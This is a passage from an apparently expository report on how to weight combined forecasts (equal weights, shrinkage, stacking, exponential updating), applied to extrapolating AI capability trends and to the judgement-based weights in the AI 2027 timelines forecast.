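Even with the limits, the estimate is not informative. With four errors, the limited weight is exactly 0 or 1 about 59% of the time, and 13% of the time all the weight goes to the less accurate model. The example also favours the limits, because the best weight, 0.92, is so close to 1 that an estimate cut down to 1 is nearly right. If both models' errors had a standard deviation of 1.0, equal weights would be best, with a squared error of 0.90, while limited weights estimated from four errors would average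 0.97. A forecaster who doesn't know which case applies risks a loss of about 8%, while five errors would bring a gain of less than 1% in the favourable case.

Limits on the weights become more useful as the number of forecasts grows. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) tested them on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects euro-area forecasts from many institutions. They chose weights for the output and inflation forecasts by minimising squared error, or by maximising the log score for whole distributions. They found this workable even with many forecasts, provided that the weights were positive and summed to one, which acts as a form of shrinkage.

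### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have had trouble improving on simple averages of forecasts by estimating weights. Stock and Watson found in 2004 that simple averages were among the best ways to combine forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. They called the repeated finding that such averages beat more sophisticated methods the "forecast combination puzzle". Wang and colleagues recount that the simple average outperformed the individual models in a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 time series.

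Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the estimated weights, and support this with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. If the best weight is one half, estimating it can only make the combined forecast worse. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore correlations between errors when estimating weights. In the example, weights proportional to 1/σ² would put 0.59 on the first model. That is far from the best weight of 0.92, but the method rarely produces an extreme estimate. With four past errors, the combined forecast's squared error averages about 1.07, slightly better than with equal weights.

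Claeskens and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual proof of optimality treats the weights as fixed, when in practice they depend on the data. Estimating the weights increases the variance of the combined forecast, and can bias it even if every individual forecast is unbiased. Suppose a quadratic and a straight line are both right on average, and periods of fast and slow progress are equally common. After a fast period, the quadratic forecasts one doubling more than the line and gets a weight of 0.8 because it has just done well. After a slow period, it forecasts one doubling less than the line and gets a weight of 0.2. The combined forecast is then 0.8 doublings above the line half the time and 0.2 below it the other half, so on average it is 0.3 doublings too high.

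Estimation error matters so much because even the largest possible gains from ideal weights are often too small to offset it, according to work by Elliott that Wang and colleagues cite. The ideal weights are equal when adding each forecast's error variance to its error covariances with the other forecasts gives the same total for every forecast. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) analyses this special case. Several smooth curves fitted to the same dates may come close to meeting this condition at short lead times.

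Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, warn against concluding that equal weights are always safe. Analysts usually discard poor forecasts before comparing methods, and researchers may be less likely to publish cases in which the simple average did badly. Structural breaks also favour the simple average, because they make old errors a poor guide to new ones. In one of their examples, the first forecast uses the true relationship and the second ignores the only useful predictor. Averaging the two equally keeps a quarter of the second forecast's extra squared error, however long the record becomes.

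The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted shows how this could happen with AI. It plateaus at 200 minutes, while a constant doubling time gave 9 hours 20 minutes for February 2026. Averaged on the scale of doublings, the two give about 5 hours 35 minutes. That is 1.1 doublings below METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, while the forecast from the constant doubling time alone was only 0.4 doublings too low. Even with equal weights, someone has to decide which forecasting models to include.

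Qian and colleagues also separate two aims that forecasters tend to confuse. One is to match the best single model without knowing in advance which it is. The other, which stacking pursues, is to beat every model with the best mixture. When the number of observations n is no larger than the square of the number of models, the unavoidable extra error from the first aim shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while that from the second shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). At twelve observations the second error is about twice the first, ignoring constants that the theory leaves open.

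### Why tests seldom find a difference

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) explain the puzzle differently in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that when forecasters fit each model first and then choose the weights, as they normally do, the standard test of whether one combination forecasts better than another can hardly detect a difference in weights. Close to the best weight, the average score barely changes. In the example above, a weight that is off by 0.42 worsens the average score by 0.093, but one that is off by 0.1 worsens it by only 0.005.

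The expected loss in score from using the wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from the best weight, while the noise in an average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of observations. The distance therefore has to exceed a threshold on the order of T^(−1/4) before the test can reliably detect it. That threshold shrinks very slowly as T grows. It is about 0.1 at 10,000 observations and 0.54 at twelve, which is more than the 0.5 between equal weights and putting all the weight on one of two models.

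Simulations by Frazier and colleagues show that the test is weak. When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. In a second simulation, equal weights were only slightly worse than the best ones. When forecasts were scored by log score, the standard test never rejected equal weights, even with 5,000 observations. A corrected test, which allows for the two steps, rejected them 20% of the time with 1,000 observations and 69% with 5,000.

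Therefore, if learned weights fail to beat equal weights, that is weak evidence that equal weights are best. But this is little help to someone with a dozen data points, who could hardly confirm that the learned weights were better even if they were.

As a remedy, Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models and the weights together. They tried it on S&P 500 returns with two models of changing volatility. The average log score per day was 3.3481 for equal weights, 3.3459 for weights estimated in the usual way and 3.3596 for the joint fit. The joint fit's advantage was far too large to be due to chance. But their proof that joint fitting does better applies to large samples. The five models of AI capability have fourteen parameters and four free weights between them, and a joint fit would have to estimate all eighteen from about ten records.

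Researchers still disagree about where the noise in a combination's performance comes from. Wang and colleagues describe work by Zischke and co-authors, who found that in large samples it comes entirely from fitting the models, not from estimating the weights. Claeskens and colleagues reached the opposite view. Large-sample results provide little reassurance for a record worth three or four independent errors, and the calculation for two models shows that estimating the weights adds substantial error even when the models themselves need no fitting.

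### Trained weights in a pandemic

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams and supplied combined forecasts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, let forecasters compare learned and equal weights in real time. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested ways of combining forecasts one to four weeks ahead for states and territories. They scored whole distributions, with lower scores being better, and set the weights from the data available at the time, before later corrections.

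One untrained method took the median of all the teams' forecasts and counted each team equally. The trained methods kept the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave team m the weight

w_m = e^(−θS_m) / (e^(−θS₁) + … + e^(−θS₁₀))

where S_m is the team's recent error relative to that of a simple baseline. The parameter θ sets how strongly the weights favour accurate teams, and a value of zero makes them equal. The researchers re-estimated θ every week, so a single fitted parameter turned the scores into all ten weights. For each team they had up to 42 scored forecasts in each of 57 places, or about 2,400 in total. Forecasts for neighbouring places and weeks are far from independent, but METR's series has nothing comparable.

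Trained weights did better for cases and deaths during development, which ended in April 2021. The researchers then stopped changing their methods and tested them on forecasts made from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. For deaths, the trained median beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week. For cases, the two trained methods scored about 2,000 and 2,400 worse on average than the equally weighted median.

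Ray and colleagues think the difference comes from how the teams' models behaved. Deaths follow cases, so recent case counts are a useful early signal, and a few teams were consistently good at forecasting deaths. Cases have no such signal, and the teams with the best recent record were often extrapolating the latest trend. In July 2021, only one team predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained methods raised its weight just as its forecasts were failing. Much the same happened with another team in the Omicron wave.

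Weights for AI trend models could fail in the same way. The quadratic would gain weight during a burst of progress and have the most influence when the burst ended. Training computation might serve as an early signal, as cases did for deaths, but developers no longer publish it for most frontier AI models.

### Where learned weights have won

Results for economic forecasts are similarly mixed. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used later data from the European Central Bank's survey to test several kinds of combination, including trimmed means, weights from past performance and least-squares estimates of the optimal weights. Only a few methods beat the simple average for output growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Qian and colleagues add that the improvement became unclear once the test included a financial crisis.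 When many methods are tried, some may beat the average by luck, so a few successes are weaker evidence.

Learned weights have done best where forecasters could train them on many series at once. The M4 competition had 100,000 series, and its top three methods all used information from the whole collection. According to Wang and colleagues, the runner-up learned how to weight nine standard models from 42 statistical features of each series. An equal-weight combination still came third on the yearly series. AI capability has a few dozen benchmarks and two main composite series, and most of them rise together, so they would provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests.

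Simulated data could replace the missing series. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial series, each mixing two standard statistical processes with a known, randomly drawn weight. The network learns to estimate the weight directly from a series. For AI capability, someone would have to decide how often the simulated progress speeds up, breaks or levels off, and the network's weight estimates would reflect those decisions.

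### Learned weights for AI capability

None of the main published comparisons of AI trend models includes a stacked forecast, with weights based on how well each model predicted later data, though one may exist elsewhere. Korenblit came closest, using predictive scores to weight a broken line against a straight one.

Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, his split of 64% to 36% corresponds to a lead of less than 0.6 points in total log score. The way one observation is treated can change the gap between two forecasts by more than that. In the earlier example, treating METR's 16-hour lower bound as an exact value shifted the gap by 1.33 points and reversed the forecasts' order.

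## Which combination methods suit a short record?

A forecaster with about four independent errors per model can either set the weights without estimating them or estimate them and keep them close to a safe default, usually equal weights. Methods that constrain the weights more tightly need less data, but their results depend more on the list of models and the forecaster's initial assumptions.

### Averages that estimate nothing

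Equal weights give each of K models a weight of 1/K. They need no past forecasts, so a forecaster can use them even at a lead time of three years, where hardly any scores exist. The result depends entirely on which models are included. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step screen by Lichtendahl and Winkler for choosing them. It first removes models that do worse than a simple benchmark, then drops one model from each pair whose errors are highly correlated. With four errors, either step could easily remove the wrong model. But the first step needs no statistics to remove a curve whose ceiling the record has already passed.

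Near-duplicates are a more common problem with AI trend models. For example, three smooth curves and a compute-scaling model might each have errors with a standard deviation of one doubling, where the curves' errors have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.5 with the compute-scaling model's. Equal weights put 25% on the compute-scaling model and give an expected squared error of 0.794, while the best weights would put 48% on it and give 0.741. A forecaster can get nearly all of that gain without estimating anything by averaging the three curves first and then averaging the result with the compute-scaling model, which gives 0.742.

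Grouping the curves this way still relies on the compute-scaling model. If that model's errors were 50% larger, the grouped average would have a squared error of 1.18, against 0.97 for the plain average of all four curves. Larger errors are a real risk, because in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, computation predicted frontier scores worse than the date did on two routes out of three.

A median or a trimmed mean limits how far one extreme forecast can pull the result. In the LessWrong reanalysis, three curves gave dates for one-month tasks and the saturating curve almost never reached them, so the four forecasts have no sensible mean. Their median is midway between the two middle dates, January and September 2028, and a trimmed mean that drops the earliest and latest forecasts gives the same date. An equal-weighted linear pool includes the saturating curve as a probability of nearly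 25% that AI never reaches the threshold. Anyone who has to plan for a plateau needs the pool, because the median date doesn't show that possibility.

A forecaster can also take the median of whole distributions, one percentile at a time. This worked well in the COVID-19 hub, which had many teams. With only four or five curves, the median mostly follows the most common shape and discards a lone forecast that turns out to be right, such as the one from the only team that predicted the Delta wave. The studies Wang and colleagues review differ on whether the mean or the median forecasts better. Trimmed means did better in Jose and Winkler's tests when the individual forecasts varied a lot, as AI forecasts do at long lead times.

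### Weights from the size of the errors

Inverse-error weights, which ignore correlation, need only one estimated number per model. If Sᵢ is the sum of model i's squared past errors, its weight is

wᵢ = (1/Sᵢ) / (1/S₁ + … + 1/S_K)

A small example shows how much steadier these weights are than those from the full Bates and Granger formula. Suppose model A's errors over four periods were 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.3 doublings, and model B's were 1.0, −1.5, 0.4 and −0.9. The table gives the weight on A under each method, first using all four periods and then leaving out each one in turn.

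| Periods used | Inverse-error weight on A | Bates and Granger weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| Without the first | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Without the second | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Without the third | 0.70 | 2.13 |
| Without the fourth | 0.59 | 1.58 |

The inverse-error weight stays between 0.59 and 0.70 when any one period is dropped. The other method gives B a large negative weight every time, and the size of that weight changes a great deal depending on which period is dropped. Wang and colleagues report that two large follow-ups to Bates and Granger's study found the same pattern, with combinations that ignored correlations beating those that used them.

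The forecaster can control how much the record counts by raising Sᵢ to a power, as Stock and Watson did. A power of 0 gives equal weights, and a power of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, a power of one half lowers A's weight from 0.64 to 0.57, and a power of 2 raises it to 0.75.

One large miss can also make up much of a model's total squared error. In the example, the second period accounts for 60% of A's total. Weights based on rank avoid this because they depend only on which model did better. With two models, weights proportional to 1/rank are always two thirds and one third, so they ignore the size of the gap in accuracy.

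Inverse-error weights fail in the same way as equal weights when the list contains near-duplicates. In the example with three curves, all four models are equally accurate, so the compute-scaling model still gets 25% of the weight. Inverse-error weights also need an exact outcome for each forecast, so they can't use a lower bound such as METR's value for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Pulling an estimated weight towards one half

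Shrinkage starts from an estimated weight, ŵ, and keeps only part of its departure from equal weights. For two models,

w = ½ + k(ŵ − ½)

where k is between 0 and 1. A larger k lets in more estimation error, and a smaller one loses more of the real difference between the models. If the best weight differs from one half by δ, and the estimate has variance v, the average squared distance between w and the best weight is

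k²v + (1 − k)²δ²

which is smallest when

k = δ² / (δ² + v)

When the best weight is 0.92, δ is 0.42. With four past errors, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.98, so the best k is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.96), or 16%. An estimate of 1.30 would shrink to 0.63. The table shows the effect of a longer record. For comparison, equal weights give a squared error of 1.090, and the best weight gives 0.997.

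| Past errors | Error without shrinkage | Share of the departure to keep | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 16% | 1.075 |
| 12 | 1.10 | 48% | 1.045 |
| 24 | 1.04 | 67% | 1.027 |

With four errors, ideal shrinkage beats equal weights by only 1.3%, and it requires already knowing δ and therefore the best weight. Estimating δ from the same four errors doesn't work, because most of the distance between ŵ and one half is noise. The square of that distance averages 1.14, more than six times the true δ² of 0.18. Putting 1.14 into the formula gives a k of 54%, but shrinkage does worse than equal weights when k is above about 31%.

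A forecaster could fix k at 16% in advance. If the two models are equally accurate, with error standard deviations of 1.0 and the same correlation of 0.8, this raises the squared error by 1.2%, from 0.900 to 0.911. The possible gain and loss are about the same size, and both matter little compared with the choice of models.

Clemen and Winkler's method, which Wang and colleagues also describe, shrinks the estimated variances and correlations of the forecast errors instead of the weights. The forecaster chooses a prior for them and decides how many observations it counts as. If the prior counts as twelve observations and the record has four, the prior gets three quarters of the influence. A forecaster could use the prior to specify that forecasts from smooth curves have correlated errors. But the formula averages the inverses of the prior and estimated covariance matrices, and a matrix estimated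 from four errors for each of five models has no inverse. The method therefore needs at least as many past errors per model as there are models, and in practice several times as many.

### Stacking with a prior or a penalty

Plain stacking with few observations often puts all the weight on one model. A prior on the weights prevents this. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of the weights, each raised to the power α − 1. When α is 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Larger values concentrate the prior around equal weights. The most probable weights are then those that maximise

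Σ log( w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ) ) + λ( log w₁ + … + log w_K )

with λ = α − 1, as Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020) show in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*. When λ is 1, the last term has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation per model, to which that model gave a density of 1 and the others gave 0. Because the logarithm falls without limit near zero, no model can lose all its weight.

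In the example with four observations, where plain stacking put a weight of 1.00 on model A, a Dirichlet prior with both parameters equal to 2 changes the condition for the best weight to

f′(w) + 1/w − 1/(1 − w) = 0

At w = 0.57, the slope f′ is 0.57 and the prior contributes −0.57. These cancel, so the weight is 0.57. Dropping the first observation lowers the weight from 0.57 to 0.50 with the prior, and from 1.00 to 0.48 without it.

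Most of that stability comes from the prior. Near equal weights, the log score of these four observations has a curvature of about 1.2 and the prior has a curvature of 8, so the data supply about 13% of the total. The record would need about 27 such observations to count as much as the prior. In the earlier example of two AI trend models 0.11 doublings apart, plain stacking usually gave all the weight to one model, whereas the same prior would usually keep the weight within about 0.05 of one half. The forecaster has then more or less chosen equal weights by choosing this prior, and a prior centred elsewhere would have held the weight near a different value just as firmly.

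Diebold and colleagues also tried a ridge penalty, which subtracts λ times the sum of squared distances from equal weights. With λ = 2, it gives 0.57 in the same example. Unlike the Dirichlet prior, it can give a model zero weight.

They compared the methods in a simulation with 20 forecasters and 20 past periods, which is close to the situation of someone with many AI curves and few outcomes. Each simulated forecaster saw its own noisy signal of a slowly changing quantity and gave a distribution for the next value. In one version all the signals were equally good. In the other, half of the forecasters had signals five times as noisy. The average log scores over 10,000 runs were:

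| Method | All equally good | Half much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.15 | −1.64 |
| Plain stacking | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Stacking with a ridge penalty | −1.15 | −1.19 |
| Stacking with a Dirichlet prior | −1.15 | −1.27 |
| Simple average of the ten that did best together | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Simple average of the best group of any size | −1.33 | −1.33 |

Equal weights lost badly when half the forecasters were poor, and plain stacking lost when all were good, because it kept only about five of the twenty. The penalised versions of stacking did at least as well as plain stacking in both cases. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty after seeing the results, and say a real forecaster almost certainly could not match these scores. The last two rows show how much this matters. An average of ten forecasters did well in both cases, but when the group size also had to be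 chosen from the record, the method picked three or four forecasters and did worse than plain stacking.

The usual way to choose λ from data is a second layer of cross-validation. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, point out that doing this exactly requires fitting each model n(n − 1) times for every value of λ. With twelve observations that is only 132 fits, which a computer can easily manage. The main obstacle is the lack of data, because we would have to choose both the weights and λ from the same few errors.

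Diebold and colleagues' test on real data is more encouraging. They combined one-year-ahead forecasts of euro-area inflation from 18 institutions, learning the weights from the previous 20 quarters. Over 75 quarters, the average log score was −1.98 for equal weights, −1.88 for plain stacking, −1.87 with a Dirichlet prior and −1.86 with a ridge penalty. Every combination beat the institution that was best in hindsight, which scored −2.02. One-year forecasts made every quarter overlap, so 20 quarters contain only about five separate years. Stacking therefore beat equal weights with hardly more independent outcomes than METR's record has.

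Part of that success may come from an artificial nineteenth forecaster, which spread its probability evenly over all outcomes. The researchers added it to the stacked versions but apparently not to the simple average. From the 2008 recession onwards, the learned weights mainly moved probability from the middle of the distribution into the tails, which corrected forecasts that had been too confident. Someone forecasting AI capability could do the same without learning any weights, by giving a small fixed weight to a very wide distribution. That weight limits the damage to the log score if a model assigns almost no density to the actual outcome.

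### Sharing one set of estimates across many series

Another remedy for a short record is to estimate one quantity from many series. For example, when METR compared success curves, one slope β shared by all AI models did better than separate slopes. METR first pulled the separate slopes part of the way towards their average, and predictions for left-out families of tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. The single slope, which is the limit of that process, scored best on both of METR's measures, squared error and likelihood. It was also less sensitive to noise in the task lengths. Correcting for that noise cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36% under the standard method but by only 6% with a shared slope.

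METR had results from about 80 task families for each slope, far more than anyone has for a forecasting weight, and the noise in separate estimates still outweighed their benefit. This supports pooling in general, but it doesn't show that pooled weights would forecast well, because the test held out task families, not later dates.

Hierarchical stacking does the same for weights, with each benchmark as a condition. Yao and colleagues tested it on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, using five models to predict which households would switch to a neighbour's well. Only 7% of respondents had at least a high-school education, and weights fitted separately to small groups like this one were nearly all zeros and ones. Hierarchical stacking kept the weights moderate and forecast best at every sample size they tried, from 100 to 2,000 households.

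Their test on polls for the 2016 US presidential election is closer to the AI problem, because the data arrived over time. They combined eight models in 50 states, forecasting one week ahead with weights learned from the latest four weeks. Hierarchical stacking performed best overall, followed by one set of weights for the whole country, separate weights for each state, and the single best model. In states with few polls, hierarchical stacking only matched the national weights. AI benchmarks all have little data, like those states, so the realistic gain over one shared set of weights is small.

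Suppose a benchmark's record is the four-observation example, and the prior lets the log of the ratio between the two weights vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 1. The benchmark's own record then moves that log ratio only about 7% of the way from the shared average towards the value that fits the record best. Forty such observations would move it 42% of the way.

The shared average is therefore what matters, and it needs independent series. AI benchmarks aren't independent, because the same AI models sit all of them. When OpenAI released o1, scores on mathematics, programming and science tests rose together, and a straight line fitted to any of them beforehand would have been too low. Suppose forecast errors for the same six months have a correlation of 0.7 between benchmarks. Twenty benchmarks would then be worth

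20 / (1 + 19 × 0.7) = 1.4

independent ones, by the formula for repeated attempts at a task. Over four separate windows, the 80 scores would be worth about 5.6. With a correlation of 0.3 they would be worth 12. Neither figure is an estimate, and the close match between the ECI and METR's time horizon doesn't provide one, because any two series that rise steadily will match closely. What counts is whether the forecasts miss in the same direction.

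Hierarchical stacking adds up the log scores as if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.7, 80 scores hold about as much evidence as 5.6 independent ones, so the method's uncertainty about the shared weights would be almost four times too small. Multiplying every score by 5.6/80 would roughly correct this, but the forecaster would have to supply the correlation.

Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, show how learned weights perform when there are many series. They compared 33 ways of combining eleven forecasting models on 50 data sets with about 90,000 series. The table shows how the average error changed relative to the median of the eleven forecasts.

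| Method | Forecasts of distributions | Single-number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one model | +0.1% | +2.6% |
| Weights from past performance | −3.7% | −1.1% |
| Best linear stacking | −5.3% | −2.5% |
| Best non-linear stacking | +1.1% | +3.3% |
| Stacking several stacked forecasts | −5.5% | −4.6% |

The researchers conclude that the results contradict the forecast combination puzzle. The comparison slightly favors linear stacking, because they picked the best of 18 linear methods by its results on the test data and had only two simple averages to choose from. Even so, linear stacking's gains over the median are consistent.

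Bosch and colleagues also reduced the learning record from five windows to one. With only two windows, the layered method still came first and linear stacking second. This result may not carry over to AI, because each data set had about 1,800 series on average, so two windows supplied thousands of outcomes. Two windows of AI progress supply a few dozen, most of them moving together. The layered method tended to do worse in the 11 of 50 data sets where the stacking methods differed widely in accuracy. The researchers suspect that it needed more data to learn which methods to trust.

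### Updating the weights after every outcome

Exponential updating starts from equal weights and changes them a little whenever an outcome arrives. Each model's weight is multiplied by e^(−η × loss) and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one, so after several rounds

w_k ∝ e^(−η × total loss of model k)

The learning rate η controls how fast the weights move. Nothing has to be estimated except, perhaps, η itself.

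The attraction of this method is a guarantee from the theory of online learning that doesn't require independent errors or a stable trend. If every loss lies between 0 and 1 and averaging forecasts never costs more than the average of their losses, a suitable η keeps the combination's average loss over T rounds within

√( ln K / (2T) )

of the loss of the best single model, whatever happens. With the eight curves in Epoch's comparison and four rounds, the limit is √(2.08/8) = 0.51. Always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question costs only 0.25 on the same scale, so a guarantee of 0.51 is worthless. Getting it down to 0.1 takes 104 rounds, or 52 years of six-month windows.

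The guarantee is easy to prove for the log score. When η is 1 and the loss is minus the log score, exponential updating changes the weights exactly as Bayesian model averaging does. The combination's total log score is then the logarithm of the average density that the K models gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. That average is at least 1/K times the best model's density, so the combination's total score is at most ln K below the best model's. With eight models, the shortfall is at most 2.08 in total, or 0.52 per forecast over four rounds. Fixed equal weights can fall short by up to 2.08 in every round, or 8.3 after four.

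Updating therefore helps most when the list contains a model whose forecast is both narrow and far from the outcome. If the sigmoid with a 200-minute ceiling had given a narrow distribution, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 would have reduced its weight almost to zero in one step, while equal weighting would have left its weight unchanged. When all the models are reasonable, updating mostly shifts the weights in response to noise.

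A smaller η slows this down. In the earlier example, twelve releases each favoured the quadratic by 0.2, and the product rule gave it 92% of the weight. If those releases carry only as much information as three independent observations, setting η to 3/12 counts the evidence about correctly and gives the quadratic 65%. A forecaster who is unsure of the effective sample size can try a few values of η and see how much the weights change.

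After a structural break, the method adapts slowly because it still counts the scores from before the break. If a model led by 2.4 points before the break and then loses 0.2 points per release, the weights take twelve releases to become equal again. One repair is to redistribute a fixed share of the total weight equally among the models after every update. With two models and a share of 10%, each model starts every round with at least 5% of the weight, so one that was wrong for years can recover quickly. The forecaster has to choose the share, but a record with one possible break gives little evidence of how often breaks happen.

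### One flexible curve that contains its rivals

Combining models may be unnecessary if a single larger model includes them all, which Yao describes as the ideal solution. The quadratic y = a + bt + ct² includes the straight line as the case c = 0, so a forecaster can fit the quadratic with a prior on c centred on zero. The prior reflects how much acceleration the forecaster considers plausible, and the estimate moves away from zero only as far as the data support.

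This turns out to be another way of setting a weight. Suppose the record has twelve evenly spaced frontier releases over three years, with independent scatter of half a doubling around the trend. The estimate of c then has a standard error of 0.18 doublings per year squared. If the fit gives c = 0.3, the quadratic's forecast at a lead time of two years is 3.4 doublings above the straight line's, or about 10.6 times as long. The prior keeps a fraction of the bend equal to

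(prior variance of c) / (prior variance of c + 0.18²)

and the forecast moves the same fraction of the way from the line to the quadratic.

| Prior standard deviation of c | Share of the bend kept | Forecast compared with the straight line's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.7 times as long |
| 0.2 | 54% | 3.6 times as long |
| 0.5 | 88% | 8.0 times as long |

Averaging the central forecasts of the line and the quadratic, with a weight of 54% on the quadratic, gives the same central forecast as the second row. Equal weights correspond to a prior standard deviation equal to the standard error, 0.18. With the flexible curve, forecasters still have to judge how fast the doubling time could plausibly change, though some may find that easier than deciding which model to believe. Autocorrelated errors would make the standard error larger than 0.18, and the prior would then matter even more.

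The flexible curve has a clear advantage over averaging two fixed forecasts because it allows for every degree of acceleration instead of only two. Its forecast interval also reflects the uncertainty about acceleration. Without a prior, the standard deviation of the quadratic's two-year forecast is about 2.2 doublings, compared with 0.6 for the straight line. These figures exclude the new AI model's own scatter around the trend.

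The approach breaks down when the larger model includes everything, because a curve with a ceiling, a break date and a term for training computation needs a prior for each. Fitting all the rivals and their weights together in one mixture, as Frazier and colleagues propose, has the same problem. Yao warns that such mixtures become unstable in small samples or when several components fit the data similarly, as smooth curves do over a short record. Stacking handles duplicates better, because adding a copy of a model already on the list can't change the best mixture.

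## How have AI forecasters set weights by judgement?

Forecasters at AI Futures and Epoch AI have combined competing models using weights they chose themselves, which they justify with arguments about how AI progress works and with their trust in particular models. Both groups published enough detail to show how much the forecasts depend on those weights.

### The weights behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

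The simpler of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. They then allowed for three curves, in which the doubling time stays constant, shrinks by 10% with each doubling, or grows by 10%. Lifland gave these curves weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and Jurkovic gave them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The simulation picks a curve with these probabilities, so its output is a linear pool of the three forecasts.

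The two also disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 working years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The dates below come from simple arithmetic on their medians, starting in March 2025, and leave out the rest of the model, including AI's effect on the speed of research.

| Curve | Weight (Lifland, Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 working years | Reaches 1.5 working months |
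|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 0.45, 0.40 | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Constant growth | 0.45, 0.50 | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Slower growth | 0.10, 0.10 | March 2039 | February 2031 |

The choice between constant and faster growth moves Lifland's date by three years and Jurkovic's by 16 months. The choice of requirement matters about as much, since it moves the date under constant growth by 28 months.

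Under faster growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so the curve reaches any required time horizon by then. At the median doubling time, a weight of 0.45 on this curve therefore implies a 45% chance of reaching the required time horizon before 2029.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for the weight. The doubling time had recently shortened, though they noted that few data points supported this. They also thought that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but they were unsure whether this holds for AI.

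Lifland's median was 2027 from the time horizon method and 2028 from the second method, which starts from the RE-Bench benchmark and estimates how long the remaining gaps would take to close. His overall median was 2030. The median of a linear pool always lies between the medians of its parts, so no weighting of these two methods could have produced 2030. He must have put considerable weight on something outside both models.

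### The dispute over faster growth

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger published a long critique of the forecast. The blogger objected that many curves fit METR's record but lead to very different futures, and that the faster curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the time horizon is today, even 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The blogger also calculated that, near the end of the curve, the time horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Developers could hardly add much computing power or train a new AI model in that time, so it is unclear what would cause the improvement.

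The critique also exposed a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the bug changed the model's median by about nine months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

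They defended the curve itself, arguing that if today's time horizon were much shorter, today's doubling time should be longer too, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. The whole curve would then shift to later dates. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it means the forecast depends heavily on the starting doubling time. If that is 7 months instead of 4.5, the curve reaches infinity in January 2031, two years later than it otherwise would.

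Lifland went further and said that 45% had been too low, for two reasons. First, an AI system far better than people at everything could do any task that people can, so its time horizon would be infinite, and it can only get there if growth eventually becomes faster than exponential. Second, long tasks depend heavily on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so improving those skills should help with many long tasks at once. The first argument has a gap, which the forecasters had acknowledged earlier. METR measures whether AI succeeds, and an AI system could beat people on tasks of every length while still failing more than 20% of the longest ones, so its 80% time horizon would be finite.

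A researcher at the Alignment Research Center objected that the data made it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. The forecasters replied that they mostly agreed with him about the data, but had based their weight on the conceptual arguments. The gap between his 5% and their 45% is therefore mostly a disagreement about the strength of the shared-skills argument, as might be expected when several curves fit the record equally well.

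Even if the shared-skills argument is right, it supports a different curve from the one that received the weight. Lifland later wrote down how hard he thought successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He expected growth to speed up substantially between tasks of weeks and tasks of months, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short time horizons. If growth stays constant until the time horizon reaches one working month, and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches 10 working years in August 2030, only eight months before the curve with no speed-up. Starting the speed-up at 15 minutes instead brings the date forward by another 28 months, which the shared-skills argument doesn't justify.

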